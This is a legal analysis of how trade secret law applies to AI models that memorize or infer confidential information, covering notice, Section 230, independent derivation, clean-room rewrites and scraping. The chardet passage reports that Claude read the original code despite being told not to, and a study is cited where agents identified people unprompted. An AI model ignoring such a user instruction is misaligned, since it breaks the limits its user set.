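A memo with the adhesive maker's name and "internal only" at the top would look more like the Genentech report, except that no person at the developer has read it. The adhesive maker could argue that the developer chose not to have anyone read it. Developers already run software over their training data to remove duplicates and poor-quality pages, so they could also search for confidentiality labels. The developer would answer that such labels appear on more harmless pages than any staff could check, including court exhibits, contract templates and ordinary emails. This seems a good answer for one page in a crawl of the whole web, but it is a poor one for a few thousand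 documents that employees selected for a specialist model.

Proving that the secret reached the defendant doesn't prove what the defendant knew. In separate litigation, Li refused to say whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI, invoking his right not to incriminate himself. xAI asked Judge Lin to infer that he had. She replied that even this inference would not show what OpenAI knew. Similarly, proof that a model memorized the memo would not show what its developer knew.

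### From the crawl to the notice letter

Much of the case therefore depends on timing. Suppose a technician breaches his confidentiality agreement by posting the memo on a forum, and the following events happen over the next year or so.

| Date | Event | What the developer has reason to know | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A crawler copies the memo | Nothing about it | No wrongful acquisition |
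| June to August | The developer trains the model | Nothing about it | No liability, even if training is a use |
| 1 October | The developer releases the model, and some users receive the settings | Nothing about it | Disclosure, but without the required knowledge |
| 15 January | The adhesive maker sends a letter with the memo, the technician's agreement and saved outputs | That the memo may be a stolen secret | Liability can begin once a reasonable developer would have checked |
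| February | The model gives the settings to more users | That a person bound to secrecy leaked them | Probable misappropriation under part (ii) |
| April | The developer trains a new model on the same files | The same | Training itself is open to challenge |

The adhesive maker probably has no claim against the developer for the outputs between October and mid-January, even if a competitor learned the settings from one of them. The table also depends on the settings still being secret when the letter arrived, which months of public outputs may have put in doubt.

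The developer could also have had reason to know earlier. If a contractor reviewing training data in April had reported a document marked as an adhesive maker's internal memo, the developer would have had reason to know before training began. If its own testers had seen the memo's heading in the model's outputs in September, it could have had reason to know then.

The developer would argue that a letter is only an accusation, and *Silvaco* gives that argument some support. Rushing refused to call Intel's conduct unethical merely because it kept running CSI's software after hearing of Silvaco's claims. CSI denied the claims, and Rushing thought an outsider could not rationally conclude that they had substance until CSI agreed to a judgment. If an accusation were enough, he warned, a company could suppress competition by threatening its rivals' customers.

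Unlike Intel, which had no source code to compare with Silvaco's, a developer can search its training files for the memo and give the model the prompts in the letter. If it finds the memo and the model produces the settings, it has to take little on the adhesive maker's word. A detailed letter would therefore probably give it reason to know within days or weeks. A vague allegation that "our confidential information may be in your model" probably wouldn't, because the developer would have nothing specific to check.

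Apple's case illustrates the difference. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 to ask what precautions OpenAI was taking with Apple's information and never got a reply. Beck Reed Riden show that Apple's main evidence of knowledge is more specific than this letter. It is an internal document for managers, marked "Need to Know", about Apple's security checks on departing staff. Tan and his colleagues allegedly passed it to recruits before they resigned. Apple argues that anyone who circulated the document can't claim not to have known about employees' confidentiality agreements, because the document refers to them.

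### Whether a training run is a material change of position

Part (iii) covers secrets learned by accident or mistake. Suppose the adhesive maker's own IT department, rather than a leaker, exposed the memo by briefly leaving a folder open to the web. Nobody stole the memo or broke a promise, so part (ii) doesn't apply. Part (iii) would make the developer liable only if it knew or had reason to know, "before a material change" of its position, that the settings were a trade secret and that it had got them by accident or mistake. If the letter arrives after such a change, the claim under part (iii) fails.

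A developer has an obvious argument that training is such a change. A large training run is expensive, and by January the developer has also signed contracts with customers who depend on the model. It can't simply take the memo out of the weights, and retraining without it would mean paying for much of the work again. The statute requires only that the person's position changed materially, and doesn't say that the secret had to be the reason for the change.

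The adhesive maker would reply that the rule exists to protect people who rely on what they have innocently learned. The developer did not rely on the settings, since it would have trained the same model at the same cost if the IT department had closed the folder a day earlier. It also doesn't have to abandon the model to respect the secret, since it may be able to block those three numbers in answers about curing. And the developer can't use the August training run to justify including the memo in a new run the following April.

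The adhesive maker's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but a court could read the wording the other way. A developer's case would be strongest if it could stop the model from giving the settings only by withdrawing the model, and weakest if a simple filter worked.

The limit applies only to part (iii), so it matters less than it may seem. In the timeline above, the technician broke a duty of secrecy, so the adhesive maker can rely on part (ii), under which an expensive training run is no defence to liability for later outputs. The training run may still affect what the court orders. When deciding on an injunction or awarding damages, a judge can consider under the UTSA a harmful change of position that the defendant made before it had reason to know of the misappropriation.

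### Deployers, fine-tuners, users and builders

Many companies could pass on the settings without ever having seen the memo. For example, a deployer might offer the model as a help desk for factories. The deployer may be disclosing the secret, because each answer goes out under its name. But it has no training files to search, and the adhesive maker sent its letter to someone else. The deployer's liability depends on what it knew itself.

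The California courts addressed this in *Cypress Semiconductor v. Superior Court* (2008), another of Silvaco's suits against CSI's customers. Silvaco discovered CSI's misappropriation in 2000, but argued that Cypress didn't know about it until August 2003. Cypress said the three-year limitation period had run out. The appeal court held that an owner can have more than one claim, each with its own period, according to Proskauer's *Cypress Semiconductor Corp. v. Superior Court, 163 Cal. App. 4th 575 (2008)* (2008). Weintraub's *Third Party Trade Secret Misappropriation and the Statute of Limitations* (2008) explains that the period for a claim against a third party starts when the owner has reason to suspect that the third party knows or should know that it holds a trade secret. So a letter from the adhesive maker to the developer does little to make a deployer liable, and the adhesive maker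 has to write to each company it wants to hold responsible.

A deployer could also argue, following *Silvaco*, that it never had "knowledge of the trade secret", because the settings were in a model that it reached over the internet. That argument works until an output containing the settings appears in the deployer's logs. Even before then, the deployer might be liable under part (iii). Rushing noticed that this part refers to knowledge that "had been acquired by accident or mistake" without specifying who acquired it, so a defendant might be liable for using a secret that only somebody else knew. He found it hard to imagine how this could happen in real life, but a good example would be a deployer selling answers from a model whose developer acquired a memo by accident.

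A company that fine-tunes a model is more exposed to liability if the memo is in its own fine-tuning data. It chose a small set of files that its staff could have read, and a memo with a competitor's name on it may have come from a new employee who used to work for that competitor. This is close to an ordinary trade secret case. If the memo was instead in the developer's original training data, fine-tuning might make the model more likely to reproduce it, as Liu and colleagues found with books. The company would then be in much the same position as any other deployer, because it would have no way of knowing what memorized text its fine-tuning had brought out.

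The engineer who asked an ordinary question and received the settings is a passive recipient in Rushing's sense, and reading the answer is not misappropriation. Using the settings in production could be, but only if the engineer had reason to know where they came from. A bare "184 °C for 11 minutes" gives no hint of the source, while an answer that attributes the figures to a competitor's internal memo gives a strong one. If the adhesive maker writes to the engineer's employer after it has rebuilt a production line around the settings, the employer has a far better claim to a material change of position than the developer does, because it relied on them. As with the developer, though, this protects the employer from liability only if part (ii) doesn't apply. Written Description says that a user who sets out to extract a competitor's secrets could be liable.

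A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies others have downloaded, even after it learns that the model memorized a secret. Suppose the developer published the weights in October and thousands of people downloaded them. If publication disclosed the settings, it did so before the developer had reason to know about the memo, so the developer is probably not liable for those downloads. But if the developer continues to offer the file after the January letter, it is making a new disclosure, this time with knowledge.

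A downstream builder with one of those copies would compare itself to Intel, which also had a file of numbers that no person could read. The comparison is imperfect because nobody could recover Silvaco's source code from the program Intel ran, whereas someone may be able to recover the settings by asking the model about curing. Until someone does, Rushing's policy argument still applies, since a contrary rule would expose everyone who builds on an open model to claims over documents they have never seen. The argument would no longer protect a builder who had received a letter with a prompt that reliably produces the settings.

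### The Section 230 defence

A developer might also argue that it isn't responsible for the text. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people who object to a social media post generally have to sue its author rather than the platform.

Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, but under section 2(g) of the DTSA, the Act is not an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes. A federal court in Massachusetts applied this provision in *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018). A company that franchised beer shops had sued Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, claiming that some reviews revealed trade secrets. The judge held that Section 230 barred the federal claim.

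The result may be different under state law, because section 2(g) covers only the federal act. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, reads the exception as including state intellectual property laws. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits it to federal ones. Section 230 could therefore bar an owner's federal claim but not its state claim in Philadelphia, while a developer in San Francisco could raise it against both.

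All this matters only if a model's output is information that someone else provided. Glassdoor's users wrote their reviews and chose to post them, whereas a model generates its answer in response to a prompt. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the members of Congress who wrote the provision, have said they don't think it covers generative AI.

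For memorized text, the claim to immunity is strongest when the output repeats the memo word for word, because the memo's author wrote every word. Even then, the author did not provide the memo to the developer, whose crawler took it from a forum. To use this defence, a developer also has to argue that its model reproduced another person's document, which the adhesive maker needs to prove in case A and which developers have denied in copyright suits. A product that searches the web and quotes a page has a better claim to immunity, since it resembles an ordinary search engine. An answer that states the three settings in the model's own wording has a very weak claim.

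Section 230 deals with liability for publishing, so it would do little to help a developer accused of wrongfully acquiring the memo or using it to build a chemistry model.

### Criminal liability

A developer could owe damages because it should have realised that a memo was stolen, but that isn't enough to convict it of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* describes the Economic Espionage Act as covering the intentional theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A separate offence covers theft to benefit a foreign government.

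In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and training systems for the benefit of China, and Foley Hoag call this the first conviction for stealing AI-related trade secrets. A similar case against a developer whose crawler happened to copy a memo seems unlikely. A developer that bought files it knew to be stolen and trained on them for their contents would face a much greater risk of prosecution. If it had also arranged the break-in, prosecutors could add other charges. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), defendants accused of stealing trade secrets can often also be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the wire fraud statute.

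## Independent derivation when the model worked the fact out

A developer has the much simpler defence of independent derivation if its model worked out the adhesive settings from public sources, as in case B. This defence depends on models being able to state facts that appear nowhere in their training data, and there is good evidence that they can.

### Evidence that models infer unstated facts

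In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could piece together a fact during training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between real cities and a place they called "City 50337", such as 16,900 km to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but that fact appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data. They hid four other cities in the same way. They gave distances only to cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden ones, and added noise so that the model couldn't match the distances to figures it had memorized.

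Ten models trained this way named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked which food people eat there, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. In another task, models saw only the inputs and outputs of simple functions and could then write definitions of most of them. They struggled with more complicated functions, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in realistic settings.

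*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this research to models that use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they are given later. But the city experiment is only weak evidence for case B. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples, all with the same label, whereas the adhesive maker's settings follow from a patent, a datasheet and some published chemistry. A model seems more likely to derive them by reasoning about these documents when someone asks about curing.

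In 2023, models were already good at reasoning from clues. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. In the researchers' example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that this person lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

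The researchers then used a commercial tool to remove place names, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%. The adhesive maker could have a similar problem if it publishes a datasheet with the curing temperature blacked out, because a model may still be able to infer the temperature from the rest of the datasheet.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that could search the web. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose real names they knew and removed the names and links from their profiles. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.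 Lermen and colleagues argue that the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at a much lower cost.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovered 79.2% of identities in a test on film ratings, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. The agents sometimes identified people during ordinary tasks, when nobody had asked them to. The competitor's engineer could similarly come across the adhesive maker's secret by asking an ordinary question about curing.

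These studies are about people, but companies can also leak information in fragments. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that read a firm's internal documents and search the web. An observer who sees only an agent's searches tries to infer the firm's private information, and searches that are harmless individually can reveal it when combined.

The closest tests to reverse engineering involve software. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) defines reverse engineering as inferring a system's hidden rules from its inputs and outputs, using examples the model receives or experiments it chooses. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models working programs and their documentation, without the source code, and asked the models to rebuild them. As of May 2026, no model had fully rebuilt any of the programs, and the best one passed 95% of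 the tests for only 3% of them.

There is less evidence about formulas and industrial processes. Sprankling describes a Google DeepMind system that started from 48,000 known crystals and predicted 2.2 million new ones, many of which scientists have since made. He also speculates that an advanced system might easily reproduce the Coca-Cola formula from the ingredients on the label and the aroma compounds that chemists have identified. Case B is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a test of how often models can reconstruct a company's real secret formula, so it is hard to say how common the case would be.

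### Why the law allows it

Section 1839(6)(B) of the DTSA contains the exclusion for independent derivation. Orrick's *Protecting Trade Secrets* (2025), a law firm's guide for AI companies, gives the example of a company that studies a competitor's published research, has authorised access to the competitor's product, and discovers something the competitor was protecting. Orrick calls independent discovery a complete defence, even if the company then sells a product that uses what it found.

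Section 43 of the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition is even closer to case B. It treats both independent discovery and the analysis of publicly available products or information as proper.

In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the Supreme Court listed independent invention, reverse engineering and accidental disclosure as fair ways to learn a secret. The UTSA and the DTSA have since narrowed the protection for people who learn a secret by accident, but not for those who derive it independently.

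Chief Justice Burger's reasons were largely about patents. If Harshaw could have stopped everyone else from growing a 17-inch crystal, it would have had better protection than a patent gives, with no duty to publish and no expiry date, and few inventors would have applied for patents. Trade secret law could exist alongside patent law because it gave weaker protection. Burger also expected that competitors who see that someone has solved a problem will often work out the solution themselves.

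The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989). Florida had banned a cheap way of copying boat hulls, making a mould directly from a finished hull, even when the hull was unpatented and the copier had bought the boat. The court unanimously struck down the ban. Justice O'Connor wrote that Florida was giving patent-like protection to designs already on public sale, whereas trade secret law leaves the public free to reverse engineer a product or create it independently. She added that the threat of reverse engineering can push inventors to develop patentable inventions.

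A state that banned using AI models to derive secrets from public documents would probably face the same challenge. Congress would have more freedom, because *Bonito Boats* was about state law interfering with a federal system.

The present rule doesn't depend on effort. A chemist who guesses the curing settings on her first morning has derived them as lawfully as one who needs ten years. The adhesive maker could object that the judges had in mind competitors who do years of research, while a model might derive the settings for a few cents. If discovery becomes that cheap, companies will have less time to profit from a secret and may invest less in finding new ones. This is a serious argument for changing the law. Separately, cheap derivation might affect whether the settings still qualify as a secret at all.

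### What the second discoverer gains

A firm that derives the settings independently can use them in production without paying the adhesive maker. It can also sell or license them, and keep them as its own trade secret if it takes reasonable measures to protect them. Sprankling describes the two firms as effectively co-owners. That term is a little misleading, because neither firm needs the other's consent for anything, including publication. If the second discoverer posts the settings online, both firms lose the trade secret.

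A competitor that uses the settings is normally unlikely to publish them, since it also benefits from keeping them secret. Sprankling worries about discoverers who have no use for what they find. He imagines someone, M, who lawfully works out the Coca-Cola formula with an AI system but cannot make and sell soft drinks. Other drinks companies may refuse to buy the formula because they suspect M stole it. M can still threaten to publish it unless Coca-Cola pays, and loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Sprankling compares M to a "patent troll", a company that makes no products and earns money by demanding payments over its patents.

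Trade secret law doesn't prohibit this, but criminal law may. Under section 223.4 of the Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted, it is extortion to obtain property by threatening harm that wouldn't benefit the person making the threat. Publishing the formula would hurt Coca-Cola without benefiting M, so Sprankling thinks M would be guilty in those states, even though M has the right to publish. The result would probably be different in a number of other states.

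Sprankling also thinks the federal extortion statute wouldn't apply, because it requires wrongful use of force, violence or fear, or a claim of official authority. This conclusion is less certain than he suggests, since federal courts have long held that fear can include fear of economic loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the threat was wrongful. He proposes amending the UTSA and the DTSA to deal with the problem.

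M's position also depends on how the model arrived at the formula. If the model had memorized it from a stolen document, M wouldn't be a second discoverer. M might believe the model had worked the formula out itself, but once Coca-Cola showed M convincing evidence of the theft, publishing the formula would probably be misappropriation.

### Case B and the notice letter

In case B, the adhesive maker has no good claim against the developer, the deployer or the engineer, because nobody got the settings from a thief or a disloyal employee. Sending the developer a detailed letter doesn't change this, because there was no leak.

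The defence could fail if the derivation wasn't independent. Suppose the engineer used to work for the adhesive maker and remembers that the cure runs a little above 180 °C for just over ten minutes. If she gives the model those figures and asks it to refine them, part of the secret is in her prompt. The model may have drawn the rest from public sources, but a court could reasonably hold that she used what she had promised to keep confidential.

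### Three tests for case C

Case C is much harder because the model had both the memo and enough public sources to work the fact out without it. Section 1839(5) covers knowledge "derived from or through" a wrongdoer, so the source of the knowledge matters, but the section doesn't settle cases with two possible sources. No court seems to have decided this question for an AI model. A court could choose from at least three tests.

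A court could hold that any exposure to the secret defeats the defence of independent derivation. This rule would be simple to apply, because the adhesive maker would need to prove only that the memo was in the training data. But a developer that trains on billions of web pages can never rule out that one of them is a leaked memo, so it could hardly ever rely on the defence. One obscure forum post could make it unlawful for a model to repeat a conclusion that any chemist could publish. The adhesive maker would then have something close to a patent on its settings, at least against developers of general-purpose models.

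Such a strict rule has little support. Courts let juries infer that a defendant used a secret if the defendant had access to it and has a very similar product, but the defendant can rebut the inference. Exposure is therefore evidence of use, but doesn't by itself make the defendant liable.

Alternatively, the defence could hold unless the memo was a but-for cause of the output, meaning that the model wouldn't have given the settings without it. Suppose a model trained on the memo gives the settings in 40% of its answers about curing, and an otherwise identical model trained without the memo gives them in 2%. If the memo only ever makes the settings more likely, it accounts for (40 − 2) / 40, or 95%, of the first model's answers that contain them. If the second model gives the settings in 30% of its answers, the memo accounts for only (40 − 30) / 40, or 25%. The standard of proof in a civil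 case is more likely than not, so the memo would count as a but-for cause if it more than doubled the rate.

A but-for test would favour developers more as models improve. A better model can derive more secrets without help, so a leaked memo in its training data would be the but-for cause of fewer outputs. Owners would lose protection even against developers that had trained on their documents. The test would also help some people who don't deserve it, such as a thief who proves that a good model would soon have derived the secret independently.

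Courts have resisted a similar argument, that the defendant could have found the secret lawfully. In *Smith v. Dravo Corp.* (1953), a company negotiating to buy a shipping-container business received that business's designs in confidence and then built similar containers. It argued that it could have learned the design by inspecting containers already in use. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was no excuse because the company hadn't done so. The court's reasoning seems to apply also to the stronger claim that a defendant would have found the secret lawfully. The time a defendant would have needed to do so usually matters more to how long an injunction lasts than to whether the defendant is liable.

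The remaining possibility is that the defence holds unless the output substantially derives from the secret. This has the most support in cases about derived use, where defendants changed or added to what they took. Under the Restatement's comments, someone who adds their own improvements is still liable if the result is "substantially derived from the trade secret", but not if the secret contributed so little that the result really came from other sources or independent creation.

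The Seventh Circuit applied this idea in *Mangren Research v. National Chemical* (1996), which involved a coating that stops rubber and plastic from sticking to moulds. A competitor hired former Mangren employees and developed a similar coating. The court upheld a verdict against the competitor even though the formulas weren't identical.

*Penalty Kick Management v. Coca-Cola* (2003) reached the opposite result. A marketing company had told Coca-Cola in confidence about a bottle label with a scrambled message that customers could read once the bottle was empty. Coca-Cola later used a similar label. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, ruled for Coca-Cola because its label didn't substantially derive from the confidential information. Since Coca-Cola had received the secret, the ruling is also evidence against a rule that any exposure defeats the defence.

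The but-for and substantial derivation tests would often give the same answer, but they differ in two situations. In the first, the model reproduced the settings from the memo but would have derived them anyway. The developer wins under the but-for test and loses under the substantial derivation test, because the settings came from the memo. In the second, the model took from the memo only the fact that this adhesive needs heat, and worked out the temperature, time and additive from published chemistry. If the model would never have proposed heat without the memo, the memo was a but-for cause. But the three settings, which are the actual secret, came from elsewhere, so the developer should win under the substantial derivation test.

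Substantial derivation seems the best of the three. It fits *Dravo*, *Mangren* and *Penalty Kick*, and it protects owners against real copying without creating liability for every large training set. But it is the hardest to apply to a model. Comparing models trained with and without the memo shows how much the memo changed the answers, but not how the model reached a particular answer. In *Mangren* and *Penalty Kick*, the courts could look at what employees had done. If neither side can show how a model reached its answer, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof.

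The choice of test matters mostly after the developer has received a detailed letter, because the developer is seldom liable before then under any of the tests.

### Clean rooms

Software companies have an established way to show that they worked independently, called a clean room. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does. A separate team that has never seen the original then writes new code from the specification.

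Companies developed the clean room method mainly for copyright, which protects code but not what the code does. Bean Kinney's *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, a law firm's article on AI rewrites, warns that a clean room may not defeat a trade secret claim. If the first team learned the adhesive settings from a leaked memo and writes "cure at 184 °C" in the specification it gives the second team, the second team has received the secret even if it never sees the memo. The first team therefore has to work from lawful sources too.

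In 2026, two disputes tested whether an AI model could serve as the clean team. One was about chardet, a widely used tool that detects a text file's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for more than 12 years, wanted a more permissive licence. He spent five days rewriting it with Anthropic's Claude and published the result on 2 March. Pilgrim objected two days later. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes his complaint that this was not a clean-room rewrite because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original code.

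Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, agrees that his process only approximated a clean-room rewrite. He knew the old code, and it was in Claude's training data. When he asked Claude to describe the old program from memory, it explained much of the design correctly, but it got parts of the structure wrong, left out several components and invented names for values that had none in the original. He had told Claude not to look at the old code, but it read some of it anyway, including a file of about 567 lines that it opened after writing the main detection engine.

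Blanchard relies heavily on comparisons of the two programs. A plagiarism detector found an average similarity of 0.04% between the new version and the previous one, whereas most earlier versions were more than 80% similar to their predecessors. Corbet replies that low similarity doesn't prove independence, because a translation into another programming language would also score low. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL and saw no basis so far for requiring the new version to use that licence. Fontana noted that nobody had identified any surviving expression that copyright would protect.

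The old code was public, so chardet could not have been a trade secret case. But it is the best real example of case C, because the model had the original in its training data and could also have worked out much of it from public standards. If the old design had been secret, the 0.04% figure would have been much less useful to Blanchard, because trade secret law can protect a design even when a model remembers it only loosely and expresses it in entirely new code. His better evidence would have been that the new program works differently, running 12 stages in sequence instead of many detectors in parallel.

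Some data is identical in the old and new versions, such as the plain character that replaces a curly quotation mark in older encodings. Blanchard explains that there is only one correct replacement. The same could be true of the adhesive settings. If the chemistry has a single best temperature, two independent researchers should find the same number.

The other dispute is closer to case A. Soon after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked, a Python rewrite called Claw-Code appeared. heise's *Claude Code Leak* attributes it to the Korean developer Sigrid Jin, who used OpenAI's Codex. Bean Kinney points out that the developer had direct access to the leaked code and didn't separate studying it from writing the new program. Using a different company's model helps little if the person directing it has read the leak. *One narrow but fast-growing scenario* (Hetzscholdt,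 2026), a report written by Claude, reaches the same view about insiders who show a model their employer's code and ask for a version that looks different.

Meeker, an open-source lawyer, is more optimistic about AI clean rooms in *The Chardet Controversy*. She argues that no developer can be completely insulated from public code, so a model can help as a neutral actor between the two teams. This works well if the model hasn't seen the original, but the model used for chardet had.

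Restricting what the model can look up isn't enough to show independent derivation either. The ProgramBench instructions quoted in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) prohibit agents from searching for a program's source code, analysing its compiled file or wrapping the original program in new code, but allow them to run the program and read its documentation. These rules are sensible for a clean room, but they can't remove anything the model memorized in training.

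A model works much better as a clean team if its training data ended before the secret existed. If the adhesive maker discovered its settings in March and the model's training data ended in January, the model can't have memorized them. The competitor would still have to keep the settings out of the prompts, block access to any leaked copies online and save a full record of the work. For an older secret, the competitor would need the developer's help to find out what was in the training data.

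### Whose derivation it is

When a model derives the settings, either the engineer who asked the question or the developer that trained the model might claim the discovery. Sprankling would give it to the user if the developer only offered a public system. The developer probably doesn't know about the discovery, while the user is best placed to use it. A user would also have less reason to invest in the idea if they feared that the developer might later demand a share of the profits. Sprankling would consider joint ownership if the developer contributed much more than access.

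Contracts will usually settle who owns the discovery. Mondaq's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Trade Secret?* notes that AI companies typically disclaim ownership of outputs, and that standard employment agreements give an employer the rights to what its staff produce. The engineer's employer would therefore normally own the discovery if it keeps the settings secret, which may be difficult if the same chatbot gives them to other users who ask.

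Who owns the result matters less when the adhesive maker sues. The engineer doesn't need to show that she worked out the settings herself, because the DTSA also permits "any other lawful means of acquisition", and getting an honestly derived answer from a model should qualify. The developer needs the defence for its own conduct, since it passed the settings on, and it can rely on the model's derivation even if the engineer's employer owns the result.

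In case C, if the settings came from the memo, neither the engineer nor the developer derived them independently. But if only the developer has received the adhesive maker's letter, the engineer could still be free to use the answer even though the developer was no longer allowed to provide it.

An engineer who relies on a model may still have a harder time in court than one who worked out the chemistry without one. A study described on the blog Written Description, by the blog's author with Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster, suggests that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation if the defendant used AI.

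## When using AI to find out a secret is improper

An engineer who asks a chatbot how to cure an adhesive is not spying, but a competitor could go further by sending millions of queries, logging in under a false name or having an AI agent search for the adhesive maker's settings. The DTSA plainly covers some of these methods, because it lists misrepresentation and electronic espionage as improper means. Methods that break no other law are harder to judge, and the two leading decisions on them involve an aeroplane and a web-scraping bot.

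### The photographs of DuPont's plant

In March 1969, DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret, unpatented process. The unfinished plant had no roof, so parts of the process were visible from directly above. Two local photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took 16 pictures from the air for a client they refused to name. DuPont's staff noticed the plane and identified the photographers by that afternoon. DuPont sued, alleging that a skilled person could work out the process from the pictures.

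The Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, deceived nobody and owed DuPont no duty of confidence. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled against them. In *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher*, Judge Goldberg (1970) held that "improper means" covers more than trespass, fraud and breach of confidence. A rival could study DuPont's finished product or do its own research, but it couldn't avoid that work by taking the process from DuPont while DuPont took reasonable precautions to protect it. Roofing over the building site to prevent what he called a "school boy's trick" would have cost an enormous amount.

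Goldberg also set limits. Competitors need some room to observe each other, and owners may have to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but they don't have to guard against spying that they couldn't reasonably anticipate, detect or prevent. The ruling came on a preliminary appeal about whether DuPont had a valid claim, so no court had yet found that the photographs revealed the process. Winfrey (1970), in *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, notes that the court never specified DuPont's precautions and guesses that they were fences.

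Goldberg wrote in the opinion that it is improper to learn a process without spending the time and money to discover it independently, unless the owner discloses it or fails to protect it. If a court applied that sentence literally to AI, it would count against an engineer who gets the curing settings from a chatbot for a few cents. But Goldberg was writing about people who took the process from DuPont, and in case B the engineer takes nothing from the adhesive maker.

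### The 43 million insurance quotes

Compulife sells access to a database of life insurance rates. Insurers publish many of the rates, but nobody could reproduce the whole database without a method known only inside the company. Anyone could get free quotes from the database on a public website, one request at a time.

A group of competitors that included David Rutstein, a former insurance agent, hired a hacker to copy quotes from that website. The appeal judge Newsom (2020) described in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* how the hacker's bot, a program that sends requests automatically, used much the same commands as an ordinary visitor's software. It requested quotes for every combination of personal details in one New York zip code and one in Florida, and collected more than 43 million in four days. This would have taken people thousands of hours. The competitors then used the data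 to offer quotes on their own websites.

The trial judge ruled for the competitors because anyone could have obtained any of the quotes. The Eleventh Circuit set that ruling aside in 2020, holding that a collection can be a secret even if each entry is public, and that taking enough entries at some point amounts to taking the collection. Public access also didn't settle whether the method was proper. Newsom reasoned that Compulife had implicitly allowed people to take as many quotes as humanly possible. A bot can take far more, so using one "may well be" improper, just as aerial photography was. He left the trial court to decide whether it was improper in this case.

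McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, objected that this was the first federal appeals decision in more than five years to expand liability for scraping. Two other appeals courts had recently narrowed that liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute.

After a second trial, the court found the scraping improper and awarded Compulife $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The Eleventh Circuit upheld this part of the judgment in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024). Judge Brasher wrote that scraping can be "perfectly legitimate" and that much of the modern internet depends on it. He objected that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code so that their queries would work, which he called deceptive.

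That is a weak test of whether using a bot is improper, because any program that queries a website has to format its requests as the website expects. Other facts seem to explain the result better. The defendants competed directly with Compulife, and the trial court found that they had taken enough of its database to threaten its business, although nobody knew what share they had taken. Rutstein had also lied to the company to get access to its data by another route.

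The defendants never claimed to have reverse engineered the database, so the court didn't have to decide whether scraping could count as reverse engineering, which the DTSA permits. Newsom also relied on a 2003 Virginia case in which a judge condemned the use of a bot, but Virginia's statute lists unauthorised use of a computer as an improper means and Florida's doesn't.

### Whether scale makes a lawful search wrongful

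*Compulife* supports the view that collecting information by machine can be wrongful even if each item is public. Sprankling would reject that view for AI. He finds the reasoning in *Christopher* questionable, because aerial photography was already common in 1969 and the photographers could have taken pictures from a neighbouring building without liability. Anyone can now look at satellite images of the whole country, so he expects a court would decide the case differently today. He argues that widespread use of AI has likewise set a new baseline for what is proper. He also thinks no lawful act should count as improper means, since trade secret law now aims to promote innovation rather than police commercial morality.

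The argument about a new baseline is persuasive, and a court could accept it without abandoning *Christopher*. Goldberg asked what an owner could anticipate and prevent, and the answer changes as a method becomes common. A company that puts a calculator on its website in 2026 should expect bots to use it. The claim that courts have stopped treating lawful acts as improper is harder to accept, because the Eleventh Circuit relied on *Christopher* again in 2024. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition also treats means as improper when they are wrongful only "under the circumstances of the case".

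Both views protect the engineer in case B who asks one question, because she collects no data from the adhesive maker and the model reasons from public sources.

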